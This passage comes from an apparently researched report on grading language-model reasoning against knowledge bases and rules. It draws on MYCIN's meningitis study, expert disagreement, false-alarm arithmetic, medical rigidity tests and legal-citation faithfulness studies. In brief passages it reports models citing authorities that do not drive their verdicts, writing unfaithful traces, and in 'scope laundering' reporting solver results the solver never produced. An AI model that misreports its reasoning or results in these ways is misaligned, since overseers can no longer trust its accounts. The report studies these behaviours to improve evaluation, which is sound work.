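Statutes can change after someone has encoded them. When Sergot and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into a program, a child of unmarried parents generally could not acquire citizenship through the father. Parliament changed this for children born from July 2006. A program based on the original Act could therefore wrongly reject a child born in London in 2010 to an unmarried British father and a mother on a student visa. The encoder also has to keep the old rule, because it still matters for people born earlier. Cyc handles this by storing statements in contexts, such as the years in which they were true, and a legal knowledge base could similarly attach dates to its rules.

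Medical advice also changes, as with MYCIN's old rule against vancomycin. MYCIN's developers updated its rules often, and it once recommended a drug combination for a fungal infection when only recent issues of specialist journals had described that treatment. Checking a model against a knowledge base that is not kept up to date in this way would count answers based on the latest research as errors.

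### When experts disagree about the answer

A complete and current knowledge base would still contradict some good doctors, because good doctors disagree with one another. Yu, Fagan and colleagues measured this disagreement in the blinded study that compared MYCIN with physicians (*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous disease. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had received served as a tenth prescription.

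Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions, which they saw in random order and in a standard format that hid the prescribers' identities. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own recommendation or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
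|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. No prescriber scored above 65 percent, which matters more for anyone writing an answer key. If the key had been one judge's opinion, even the best prescriber would have been marked wrong about a third of the time on average.

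A single vote could change a verdict. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges. The other four added chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. A majority required five votes, so this case counted against MYCIN.

The judges' opinions also differed from the laboratory results. Specialist 5 never missed a treatable cause, yet the judges accepted fewer than half of this doctor's prescriptions. Specialist 1 missed one and still had the highest rating of any human. The two differed partly because good treatment must also cover other likely causes and avoid unnecessary drugs.

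All ten patients had a disease that MYCIN's rules covered, so the study tested the quality of those rules but not how often they would apply to patients in general. Yu and colleagues expected that there would have been more agreement if the cases had been more routine.

More recent studies find similar disagreement. In *Infection-embedded penicillin allergy de-labelling delivers immediate antimicrobial stewardship gains*, 16 respondents, mostly consultant microbiologists, chose from guideline-based treatment options for 20 patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. For 10 of the patients, no option won a majority, and overall agreement was low (kappa 0.28). *Systematic culture of central catheters and infections related to catheters* examined treatment choices for 123 newborns in intensive care. Experts agreed weakly on which antibiotics to give before the cause was known (kappa 0.396)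 and somewhat better on whether those antibiotics suited the microbe the laboratory later found (0.557).

An answer key can allow for disagreement by accepting several answers, as MYCIN's judges did. Its builders can also drop disputed cases, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did with 15 exam questions. Dropping cases makes the key more reliable, but it removes the hard ones, where people might most want to know whether a model reasons well.

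### What gaps and false alarms do to a check

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reasoning steps are wrong, and that the knowledge base covers 60 percent of both the wrong steps and the correct ones. Among the steps it covers, the check flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 57 |
| Covered and passed | 3 | 513 |
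| Not covered | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The check catches 27 errors, misses 23 and raises 57 false alarms. Only 27 of its 84 flags are right, or about a third.

More coverage would not improve that proportion. If e is the share of all steps that are wrong, then:

> share of flags that are right = 0.9e ÷ (0.9e + 0.1(1 − e))

Coverage doesn't appear in the formula because it affects correct and wrong steps equally. With full coverage, the check would catch 45 errors but raise 95 false alarms, so about a third of the flags would still be right. Reducing the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent would help much more. At the original coverage, the check would then raise about 11 false alarms, and 70 percent of the flags would be right.

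False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, about 8 percent of the flags would be right.

In this example, a pass is more informative than a flag. Of the 516 steps that the check covers and passes, 3 are wrong (0.6 percent), compared with 20 of the 400 it doesn't cover (5 percent). A reviewer could skip the passed steps, read the other 484 and still see 47 of the 50 errors. This works only if the check reports uncovered steps separately from passed ones.

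Assuming equal coverage is probably too optimistic. Models are likely to make more mistakes on rare diseases and unusual disputes, which the builders of a knowledge base can also easily leave out. If the knowledge base covered only 30 percent of the wrong steps, the check would catch 13 or 14 of the 50 errors.

False alarms can outnumber real errors in practice as well. Garrido-Merchán and Puente compared 76 facts drafted by GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a public knowledge base of more than 100 million items. The automatic comparison confirmed 36 facts and contradicted 26, but when the researchers inspected those 26, they found that 24 were correct. In one case, the program rejected Shakespeare as the author of "Hamlet" because it had linked the title to a 1948 film. Wikidata contained no answer for another 13 facts, and the comparison confirmed none of the nine claims about who had influenced whom.

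### Can language models fill the gaps?

Gray and colleagues tested whether language models can compile a factor catalogue from court opinions in US cases about whether police had reasonable suspicion that a driver was carrying drugs. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 each read extracts from 50 cases, ten at a time, and proposed factors such as visible nervousness. Either a person or a language model then merged and reworded the proposals into a final list. To compare the lists with one written by experts, the researchers recorded which factors were present in each case and trained two statistical programs to predict the court's decision from them. The table shows how well the predictions matched the decisions, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

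| Who wrote the list | Who found the factors in the cases | Match with decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Experts | Language models | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Language model, refined by a person | Language models | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Language model alone | Language models | 0.08 to 0.36 |

Human refinement seems to have helped, but the test set had only about 35 cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Prediction is also an imperfect test of a catalogue. All the new lists included the officer's training and experience, which courts often mention. According to Gray and colleagues, this affects how much a judge believes the officer but is not a reason to suspect the driver. A checker that used such a list would approve a legal argument that wrongly treats it as one.

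Llama's suggestion of disguise or deception as a factor was more useful. It was based on a case in which the driver had boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. The researchers had not noticed this passage and thought the factor might belong in the experts' catalogue. Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, have since used a language model to propose, criticise and revise factors for car and life insurance disputes, and applied the results in a program for resolving such disputes.

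Simple facts are easier to extract. Garrido-Merchán and Puente found that 99.2 percent of the facts drafted by Claude Sonnet 3.7 were accurate, as were 99.6 percent of those drafted by GPT-4.1. The facts concerned famous people and events, such as Plato and the French Revolution, which the models had probably read about many times. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that GPT-4.1 can produce about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50, or less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with nearly $7 for an entry in Cyc. But writing a fact about Plato takes much less thought than writing a general rule with exceptions, and the accuracy figures don't measure how many important facts were missing.

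Rules are harder to get right. In the food assistance study, for example, o1 wrote a rule that exempted every student. Converting a whole text can also lose distinctions that matter. Sadowski and Chudziak gave six models 2,346 multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. Each model answered once from the original text and once from an ontology it had written from that text. Accuracy was 8.4 to 27.4 percentage points lower with the ontology, depending on the model and the method of writing the ontology. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest drop, from 75.1 to 66.7 percent.

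The losses were small for simple questions, such as whether a company's board may consider only the financial side of an offer. They were largest for a question about when directors may change their recommendation to shareholders. The answer can depend on whether keeping the recommendation would "more likely than not" breach the directors' duties or "could reasonably be expected" to do so. The ontologies tended to reduce such wording to a single concept, "likely violation of fiduciary duties". Even if every entry in such an ontology were true, checking a model's reasoning against it could not reveal that the model had applied the wrong standard.

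The models in this test read the ontologies as text, without an inference engine, and the researchers left out one method's steps for finding and repairing errors. Better tools might preserve more of the meaning.

### When a model helps write its own answer key

A model that drafts a knowledge base can introduce its own mistakes into it. Suppose the model has learned the false claim that *Bacteroides* needs oxygen and includes it as a rule. Its own reasoning will then pass the check, while a model that correctly identifies the organism as anaerobic will fail. The score partly measures agreement with the model that drafted the knowledge base, and it favours models trained on similar text. Drafting the knowledge base with a different model from the one being tested helps only if the two make different mistakes.

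Expert review can correct the errors it finds in a knowledge base. For *SCoRE* (2025), a test of common-sense reasoning, eight graduate students reviewed every entry in the knowledge base and revised about 15 percent. Ten students then checked a tenth of the questions generated from it and traced each error back to the entry that had caused it. The paper reports complete accuracy after these corrections, but checking a tenth of the questions can't rule out errors in the rest.

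The reviewers also need to know the field. In Gray and colleagues' study, the person who refined the factors was new to this area of law and kept the officer's training as a factor, which an expert in drug cases would probably have removed.

Careful review can become the new bottleneck. An expert who spent one minute on each fact would need more than 400 hours to review 25,000 facts that a model had drafted in one hour. If 0.8 percent of them are wrong, the rate in Claude's sample, there are about 200 errors to find. Reviewing only the entries that a check uses would save time but leave errors in the others.

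Omissions are harder to find than mistakes, because a reviewer sees only what the model wrote. An expert can estimate them by writing the rules for a small topic before seeing the model's draft. If the expert writes 50 correct rules and the draft contains 40 of them, it covers roughly 80 percent of that topic. This overestimates coverage if the expert and the model omit the same unusual cases.

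## Does grading by rules reward rigid reasoning over sound judgment?

Grading by rules can reward rigid reasoning, because a check that measures agreement with a rule counts every departure as an error, including those a good doctor or judge would make. How much this distorts a grade depends on how often the rule gives the wrong result and how well a model recognises those cases. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many medical models kept to a familiar pattern when the facts ruled it out, although the best of them did as well as physicians on one test. Nobody appears to have measured whether grading by rules makes models more rigid.

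### Where rules go wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it applies to a bicycle or to roller skates. Hart thought that lawmakers cannot avoid such doubts because they cannot foresee every case. This open texture is why the British Nationality Act program left the judgment of "good character" to a person. If the person encoding a rule settles a doubt with a fixed test, a model that settles it in another reasonable way will lose marks.

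A clear rule can also give the wrong result. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains this by comparing a rule with its purpose. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that diners can eat undisturbed. The ban is too broad because it keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog, and too narrow because it lets in a screeching parrot. A model that reasoned from the purpose would admit the dog and turn away the parrot, and a check against the written rule would mark both decisions wrong.

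The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made a more sweeping objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). In their account, beginners follow rules, but experts recognise a situation as similar to others they have met and respond without working through rules. Programmers who press an expert for rules therefore get a beginner's rules. The brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read aloud to him while he played fast games against a slightly weaker master, and Kaplan still held his own.

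That result suggests that skilled play needs little conscious calculation, but it doesn't show that written rules lead to worse decisions. MYCIN's rules did at least as well as Stanford's specialists in the blinded study of meningitis treatment. The Dreyfus argument is a bigger problem for step checks than for expert systems, because if experts don't reason in steps, comparing a model's steps with rules may score a model that writes like a textbook higher than one that writes like an experienced doctor.

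### Why following a rule is often better than using judgment

Schauer also defends rules because they limit what officials can do and let people plan for how officials will act. Someone who meets the written conditions for food assistance should not have to depend on a caseworker's sympathy.

Discretion can also hide bias and error. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions* argues that probation and parole officers may concentrate on information that demonstrably does not predict how offenders behave. An officer may never discover this mistake, because nobody compares the officer's predictions with what offenders later do.

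When researchers compare experts with simple formulas, the formulas usually match or beat the experts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole score that counted how many of 21 factors, such as work history and type of offence, were favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success on parole, but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

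The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book and found that the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the research since the 1920s and found formal methods about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the breakdown of the same 136 studies:

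| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formal method clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Experts clearly better | 8 |

"Clearly better" means a gap at least as large as that between 60 and 50 percent correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field in which experts have the advantage.

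The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes defends formulas whose weights nobody has optimised. In one early study that Grove and Meehl describe, a researcher built a scale from 30 factors, choosing their weights by judgment, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 percent.

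Recht argues that this pattern follows almost automatically from how researchers set up the contest. There are only a few possible outcomes, both sides work from recorded data, and the winner is whichever side is right more often on average. Suppose 100 patients look identical in their records and 90 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for everyone is right 90 times. A doctor with no further information who picks ten patients as likely to die will be right 82 times on average (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1).

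Judgment can improve on the formula only if the expert notices something the formula leaves out. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 percent. Meehl accepted this, but insisted on keeping count of how often such insights turn out to be right.

These studies are weaker support for grading by rules than they first appear. Researchers tested the formulas against actual outcomes, such as who committed another crime. Nobody has tested CATO's rules for significant distinctions in this way, or even compared them with a panel of lawyers. Grove and Meehl do expect a formula built from local experts' pooled judgment to do at least as well as those experts, and the electroshock scale is an encouraging example, but someone still has to check that prediction against results for each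 set of rules. Meehl also thought expert judgment was indispensable for open-ended questions, and many reasoning traces answer questions of that kind, such as what else could explain a patient's symptoms.

### How the better model can get the lower score

In an invented example, a check measures agreement with an imperfect rule across 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes. The rule gives the right outcome in 90 ordinary cases and the wrong one in 10 exceptions. Model A always follows the rule, while Model B sometimes departs from it.

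| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases right (of 90) | 90 | 88 |
| Exceptions right (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| **Right overall** | **90** | **96** |
| **Agrees with the rule** | **100** | **90** |

Model B's answers match the rule in the 88 ordinary cases it gets right and in the two exceptions it gets wrong. The check gives A a perfect score and B only 90, although B is right more often.

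Let r be the number of exceptions that B recognises and d the number of ordinary cases in which it departs from the rule needlessly. Then:

> B's lead over A in correct answers = r − d
>
> B's shortfall in agreement with the rule = r + d

Here B gives 8 − 2 = 6 more correct answers but scores 8 + 2 = 10 lower on agreement. The check penalizes good and bad departures equally, so it can't distinguish a perceptive model from a careless one.

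But departing from the rule helps B only if exceptions are common enough. Suppose that only one case in 100 is an exception, and that B recognises it but also departs needlessly from the rule in three of the other 99. B is right in 97 cases and A in 99, so the check correctly ranks A higher. If B keeps the rates from the table, recognising 80 percent of exceptions and departing needlessly in 2.2 percent of ordinary cases, it is right more often than A only when more than about 2.7 percent of cases are exceptions.

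But if missing an exception does five times as much harm as a needless departure, B is the safer model even when only one case in 100 is an exception. Per 100 cases, A's one missed exception causes 5 units of harm. B's errors cause about 3.2 units, 1 from missed exceptions and 2.2 from needless departures. An agreement score can't show which of these situations applies. Finding out requires a sample of cases with known outcomes, or at least cases that experts have judged without reference to the rule.

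### Do medical models miss exceptions?

In psychology, the "Einstellung effect" is the tendency to apply a familiar solution when the situation calls for a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions designed to provoke this effect. In one, a patient who takes a blood thinner is less alert than usual, which would normally suggest a brain scan to look for bleeding. But the patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, and the right choice is to gather more information.

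Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The best models available in December 2024 scored 48 to 52 percent, and several scored below 20 percent, roughly what guessing would achieve. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended taking another reading on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

A year later, newer models had caught up. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to models that reason at length before they answer. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians. Of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude answered 11 correctly in a clear majority of repeated attempts, but it answered another five wrongly just as consistently.

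The questions are deliberately strange, so the scores don't measure how often a model would miss an exception in a clinic. About half of the questions also include an option to seek more information. A model that tends to choose this option could do well on some questions without noticing what makes the case unusual.

The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes another test, in which researchers replaced the correct answer to each of 68 medical questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 37 for GPT-4o, but by only 9 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. This is weaker evidence of rigidity, because exam questions normally include a right answer, and a model may therefore choose one of the remaining options even when it can identify them all as poor.

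The largest test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture of recent models. It has 5,383 pairs of cases built from DDXPlus, the collection of computer-generated patients. Each pair contains an ordinary case and an altered version of it. To make the altered version, a language model replaces the findings that separate the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, using the knowledge base's description of the rival. It leaves the rest of the case unchanged, and the rival becomes the correct diagnosis. The "bias trap rate" is how often a model that diagnosed the ordinary case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

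GPT-5 diagnosed 54 percent of the ordinary cases correctly. In the pairs where it did so, it fell into the trap on 52 percent of the altered cases, diagnosed 29 percent correctly and gave a third diagnosis for the other 19 percent. The trap rate was 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's reasoning ignored the decisive finding in more than a third of its errors.

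Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 percent. But the researchers had selected patients for whom the program behind DDXPlus gave the correct diagnosis and its rival nearly equal probabilities. Such patients are unusually hard to diagnose, which partly explains why even the ordinary cases were so difficult.

*MedEinst* also shows that grading by rules can expose rigid reasoning as well as reward it. If a knowledge base describes what separates two similar diseases, a grader can use it to penalise a model for jumping to the usual diagnosis. The risk of rewarding rigid reasoning comes mainly from knowledge bases that contain the general rule but not its exceptions.

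Structured checks can make a model somewhat more flexible. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3 32B that lists the patient's findings, looks up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diagnoses, and penalises any diagnosis whose expected findings are missing. The trap rate fell from 43 to 38 percent, and to 34 percent when the system could also draw on earlier training cases. When the system solved the ordinary case in a pair, it also solved the altered case 36 percent of the time with the checks alone, up from 29 percent without them. Adding the training cases greatly improved the diagnosis of ordinary cases but did not raise this share further.

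Models can also follow rules too loosely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 2,400 real patient cases in which earlier models often failed to follow guidelines and were sensitive to the order in which they received information. A check against the guidelines would rightly have lowered those models' scores. Models that follow rules too strictly need a different correction, but a single agreement score rewards only closer adherence to the guidelines.

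None of these tests compares a model before and after training on a rule-based reward, so they can't show whether such training causes rigidity. The closest evidence comes from the model that became much better at picking paths in UMLS but worse at listing patients' diagnoses, a result that could have several other explanations.

### When clinicians depart from the rules

Doctors regularly override computerised warnings. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), by Nanji and colleagues, examined about 157,000 warnings about prescriptions. Doctors overrode 53 percent of them, and the researchers considered 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate.

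In the terms of the invented example, r was slightly larger than d, so the doctors' overrides did a little more good than harm if each mistake matters equally. But the results varied widely by type of warning. Reviewers approved 92 percent of the overrides of allergy warnings and only 12 percent of the overrides of warnings about kidney function. A grader that penalised every override would be unfair to doctors who ignored an allergy warning and mostly fair to those who ignored a kidney warning. It would need a separate record for each kind of rule to account for this difference.

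Departures look better justified when doctors record a medical reason. For *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures* (2010), Persell and colleagues had other doctors review about 600 cases in which a physician had documented why a patient should not receive the recommended care. The reviewers found about 94 percent of the exceptions appropriate and 3 percent inappropriate. The difference between the two studies can't be credited entirely to the written reasons, because treatment guidelines and automatic drug warnings are very different kinds of rules. Both studies also relied on other clinicians' opinions rather than on what happened to the patients.

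### Making room for good exceptions

The simplest remedy is to accept several lines of reasoning, and MYCIN's judges used a form of it. It is also well justified in law, because experts disagree about what a precedent requires. Canavotto and Horty show that a model of precedent with intermediate concerns and one without them can each require a decision that the other leaves open.

A variation on their ice cream example shows how. Emma folded her clothes, turned in her homework and was inattentive in class. Her parents decide that the homework outweighs the inattention, so she counts as having behaved at school. She also behaved at home, so they allow the ice cream. Another child folded his clothes and was inattentive, but had no homework to turn in. If the parents compare only the specific acts, folding clothes already outweighed inattention in Emma's case, so they must allow the ice cream.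 If they reason in terms of behaviour at home and at school, they have never decided whether good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, so they may refuse.

A check could accept both lines of reasoning here, but it would then be easier to pass. In a case with only two possible outcomes, every answer would pass a check that accepts both conclusions, so the experts have to specify which reasons make each conclusion acceptable. That means writing at least two sets of rules and keeping them up to date.

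**Representing the values behind the factors.** A knowledge base can also record why each factor matters. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, use a method in which each factor favours one side and promotes a social value. The factor for security measures, for example, favours the plaintiff, and the value behind it is that people should make a reasonable effort to look after themselves. The program infers preferences in three steps:

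1. If a court decided for the side with factor X despite factor Y, X outweighs Y.
2. The value behind X therefore outweighs the value behind Y.
3. Other factors that promote the first value therefore outweigh other factors that promote the second.

This lets a check assess an argument about a conflict that no court has decided, where plain factors would give only "not covered". It is also closer to Schauer's point, since it compares the purposes of rules as well as their wording. The software, called CATE, warns the user if a new preference contradicts an earlier one.

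But the third step can produce seriously wrong conclusions. Suppose a court decided for a plaintiff who had taken security measures, even though a competitor could have worked out the secret from the product. Suppose also that an encoder assigns both this reverse-engineering factor and independent research to the value of free competition. The program would then infer that a plaintiff with a nondisclosure agreement should beat a defendant who discovered the information through independent research. Trade secret law generally allows independent discovery, so a model that correctly sided with the defendant would fail the check.

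Chorley and Bench-Capon recognise that factors may promote a value to different degrees. Their experiments examine this question, but they caution that a limited number of cases from one area of law can't settle it. The method also requires someone to assign a value to every factor, and it lets the user add preferences that no case supports. It is more useful for showing which value judgments an argument depends on than for deciding whether those judgments are right.

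**Requiring a reason for each departure.** A check could let a model depart from a rule if it states a reason that a program can confirm. The question about the patient without a brain shows how this might work. Shidara and colleagues write its logic out in roughly this form:

- **Default rule:** if a patient takes a blood thinner and is less alert, suspect a brain bleed.
- **Background knowledge:** a brain bleed requires a brain, and a patient with anencephaly has none.
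- **Fact that defeats the default:** this patient has anencephaly.

The background knowledge and the last fact together imply that there is no brain bleed, so an inference engine could confirm the model's reason for not ordering a scan. Defeasible logic, which ranks exceptions above general rules, is an existing way to store such knowledge.

The invented ranking example shows how many exceptions the encoders would need to add. If they cover five of the eight cases that Model B recognised, both models score 95, because Model A now loses marks in those five cases and B still loses marks for three good departures and two needless ones. If they cover all eight, B leads by 98 to 92. The check can therefore rank the models correctly without every exception, but it needs most of the ones that a good model will notice.

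Persell's study gives some support for asking doctors to record their reasons. The support is weaker for models, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. A check should therefore give credit only when it can confirm both the facts in the reason and the principle that connects them to the exception. Some good reasons will fail this test because the knowledge base lacks the relevant fact.

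Experts can review just the cases in which a model and the rule disagree. For Model B, that means reviewing ten cases instead of all 100. But B is already right in eight of those ten, so the experts improve its results only if they are right more than 80 percent of the time, and selecting for disagreement picks out difficult cases. They also never see the two exceptions in which B wrongly followed the rule.

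A single expert may not be good enough at finding errors in reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) asked models and people to find errors in written solutions to difficult problems. On medical exam questions, one clinician correctly described the error in 34 percent of the flawed solutions, while the best model did so in 80 percent. On a separate set of answers about surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians correctly described the error in 85 percent of the flawed sentences, compared with 82 percent for the best model. The surgery test used a different format and its human comparison covered only 39 flawed sentences, so the improvement over one clinician may not all come from having three people.

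Reviewers might do better when a program has already pointed out the rule and the disagreement, but *FindTheFlaws* did not test this. A panel also costs three times as much as one expert, and Recchia and colleagues note that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are already expensive. It would make sense to save panels for conflicts where a mistake could do serious harm.

Experts can also write a rubric for each case, deciding in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for 5,000 health conversations, using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets it. A physician who writes criteria for one patient can account for that patient's unusual circumstances, so the rubric can reward a justified exception that a general rule would penalise.

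HealthBench also tested its grader, GPT-4.1, and found that the model's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That is reasonable evidence that a model can apply such criteria, but it doesn't establish that the criteria are right. A sound approach can still lose marks because the rubric's author did not think of it.

The main drawback of rubrics is that they don't carry over to new cases. HealthBench has almost ten criteria per conversation, and a new conversation needs new ones, whereas a rule in a knowledge base applies to every case that meets its conditions. Rubrics therefore suit a test set better than everyday monitoring. Evaluators could write them for a few hundred cases in which experts believe the general rule fails, then compare models' scores on those cases with their agreement with the rule elsewhere. A model like A would do well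 only on agreement with the rule, and a careless model would do poorly on both measures.

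## Does a line of reasoning that passes show how the model decided?

A line of reasoning that passes a check shows that a model can write steps experts would accept, but not that those steps led to its answer. In one test, seven open models usually named the right legal authority, but they often kept the same verdict when researchers swapped that authority for an unrelated one. Reading a model's explanations does make its answers to similar questions easier to predict, so the explanations carry some information about how it decides. But to find out whether a particular step mattered, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

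### Correct steps and faithful steps

A check counts a step as correct if it agrees with the knowledge base. A trace is faithful if its steps reflect what produced the answer. Either can occur without the other, as the example of the invented patient who takes warfarin and needs metronidazole can show.

Suppose a model recommends closer monitoring of the patient's clotting on the grounds that metronidazole strengthens warfarin. This matches the knowledge base, so the step passes. But the model recommends the same monitoring after every bowel operation, and would have done so even if the patient had never taken warfarin. Its reasoning is therefore unfaithful, although it is correct. A second model has learned that metronidazole weakens warfarin and recommends a higher dose of warfarin for that reason, which it would not have done without the metronidazole. This trace fails the check because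 the reasoning is dangerously wrong, but the reasoning is faithful, so a developer could learn more about the model from it than from the first trace.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) makes the same distinction for legal citations. A model can invent a citation while its verdict still follows the real law, or it can cite a real and relevant authority that has no effect on its verdict. A program that looks up citations catches only the invented ones. In scope laundering, where a model reports a logical result that the solver did not produce, a program can compare the two results, but in other cases there is usually no second result to compare.

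The word "faithfulness" has other meanings in this field. The 2025 study of legal arguments by Zhang and colleagues has it in the title, but measures whether models invent factors, which is a matter of correctness. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses it in the sense meant here. After each answer, the model states which pieces of outside information it relied on, and it can make two kinds of error:

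- **Omission:** a piece of information influenced the answer, but the model does not list it.
- **False attribution:** the model lists a piece of information that did not influence the answer.

The first model in the warfarin example makes both errors, because it attributes its decision to the drug interaction and leaves out the operation. A knowledge base can't reveal either error, since it contains facts about drugs, not about what influences the model.

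### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on the legal authority that models name. They gave a model the facts of a case twice, once with the right authority and once with an unrelated one, and compared the verdicts. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. They ask the model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and separately whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

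They ran similar tests on three other collections. For US Supreme Court opinions, they changed the area of law that the model had to confirm or reject. For confidentiality agreements, they changed the obligation it had to look for. In the third collection, CaseHOLD, the model picks the correct summary of a precedent from five options. There they changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe".

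The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. Their verdicts changed in 30 to 77 percent of the human rights and Supreme Court cases, 43 to 50 percent of the contracts, and 0 to 22 percent of the CaseHOLD questions.

The lowest figures are the least worrying, because a careful lawyer who read the CaseHOLD excerpt would probably pick the same summary whatever the precedent was called. The excerpt may already contain everything that matters. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this.

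The figures for the other collections are also hard to interpret, because an unchanged verdict can be right both times. If a government violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" to both questions. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases where the two correct answers differ. This test is fairer because a model that applied both authorities correctly would change its verdict every time. The table shows how often five models changed their verdicts.

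| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 48% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 37% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 47% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 67% | 67% |

These rates look worse when compared with guessing. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would change its answer half the time. Ordinary mistakes also lower the rate. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, its verdict changes when it gets both questions right or both wrong:

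> share of verdicts that change = a² + (1 − a)²

In the original sample, Qwen3 8B was right about Article 8 in 89 percent of the cases it answered. If it were as accurate about both articles in the fairer sample, its verdicts on the two would differ about 80 percent of the time, but they differed only 48 percent of the time. The model seems to have leaned towards the same verdict whichever article the question named.

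However, swapping the article also changes the question. When the two questions have different correct answers, an unchanged verdict must be wrong for one of them, so the test comes close to measuring whether a model can answer both correctly. A model could consider Article 3 carefully and still reach the wrong verdict. The results are better evidence that models can name an authority without applying it correctly than that they ignored it.

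The named article seems to have had some effect, since swapping it in the original sample changed 31 to 59 percent of verdicts, while rewording the human rights question without changing its meaning changed only 14 to 23 percent. But replacing the article with a made-up authority that has no legal standing changed 10 to 52 percent, and for both Qwen3 models this had a larger effect than swapping in another real article.

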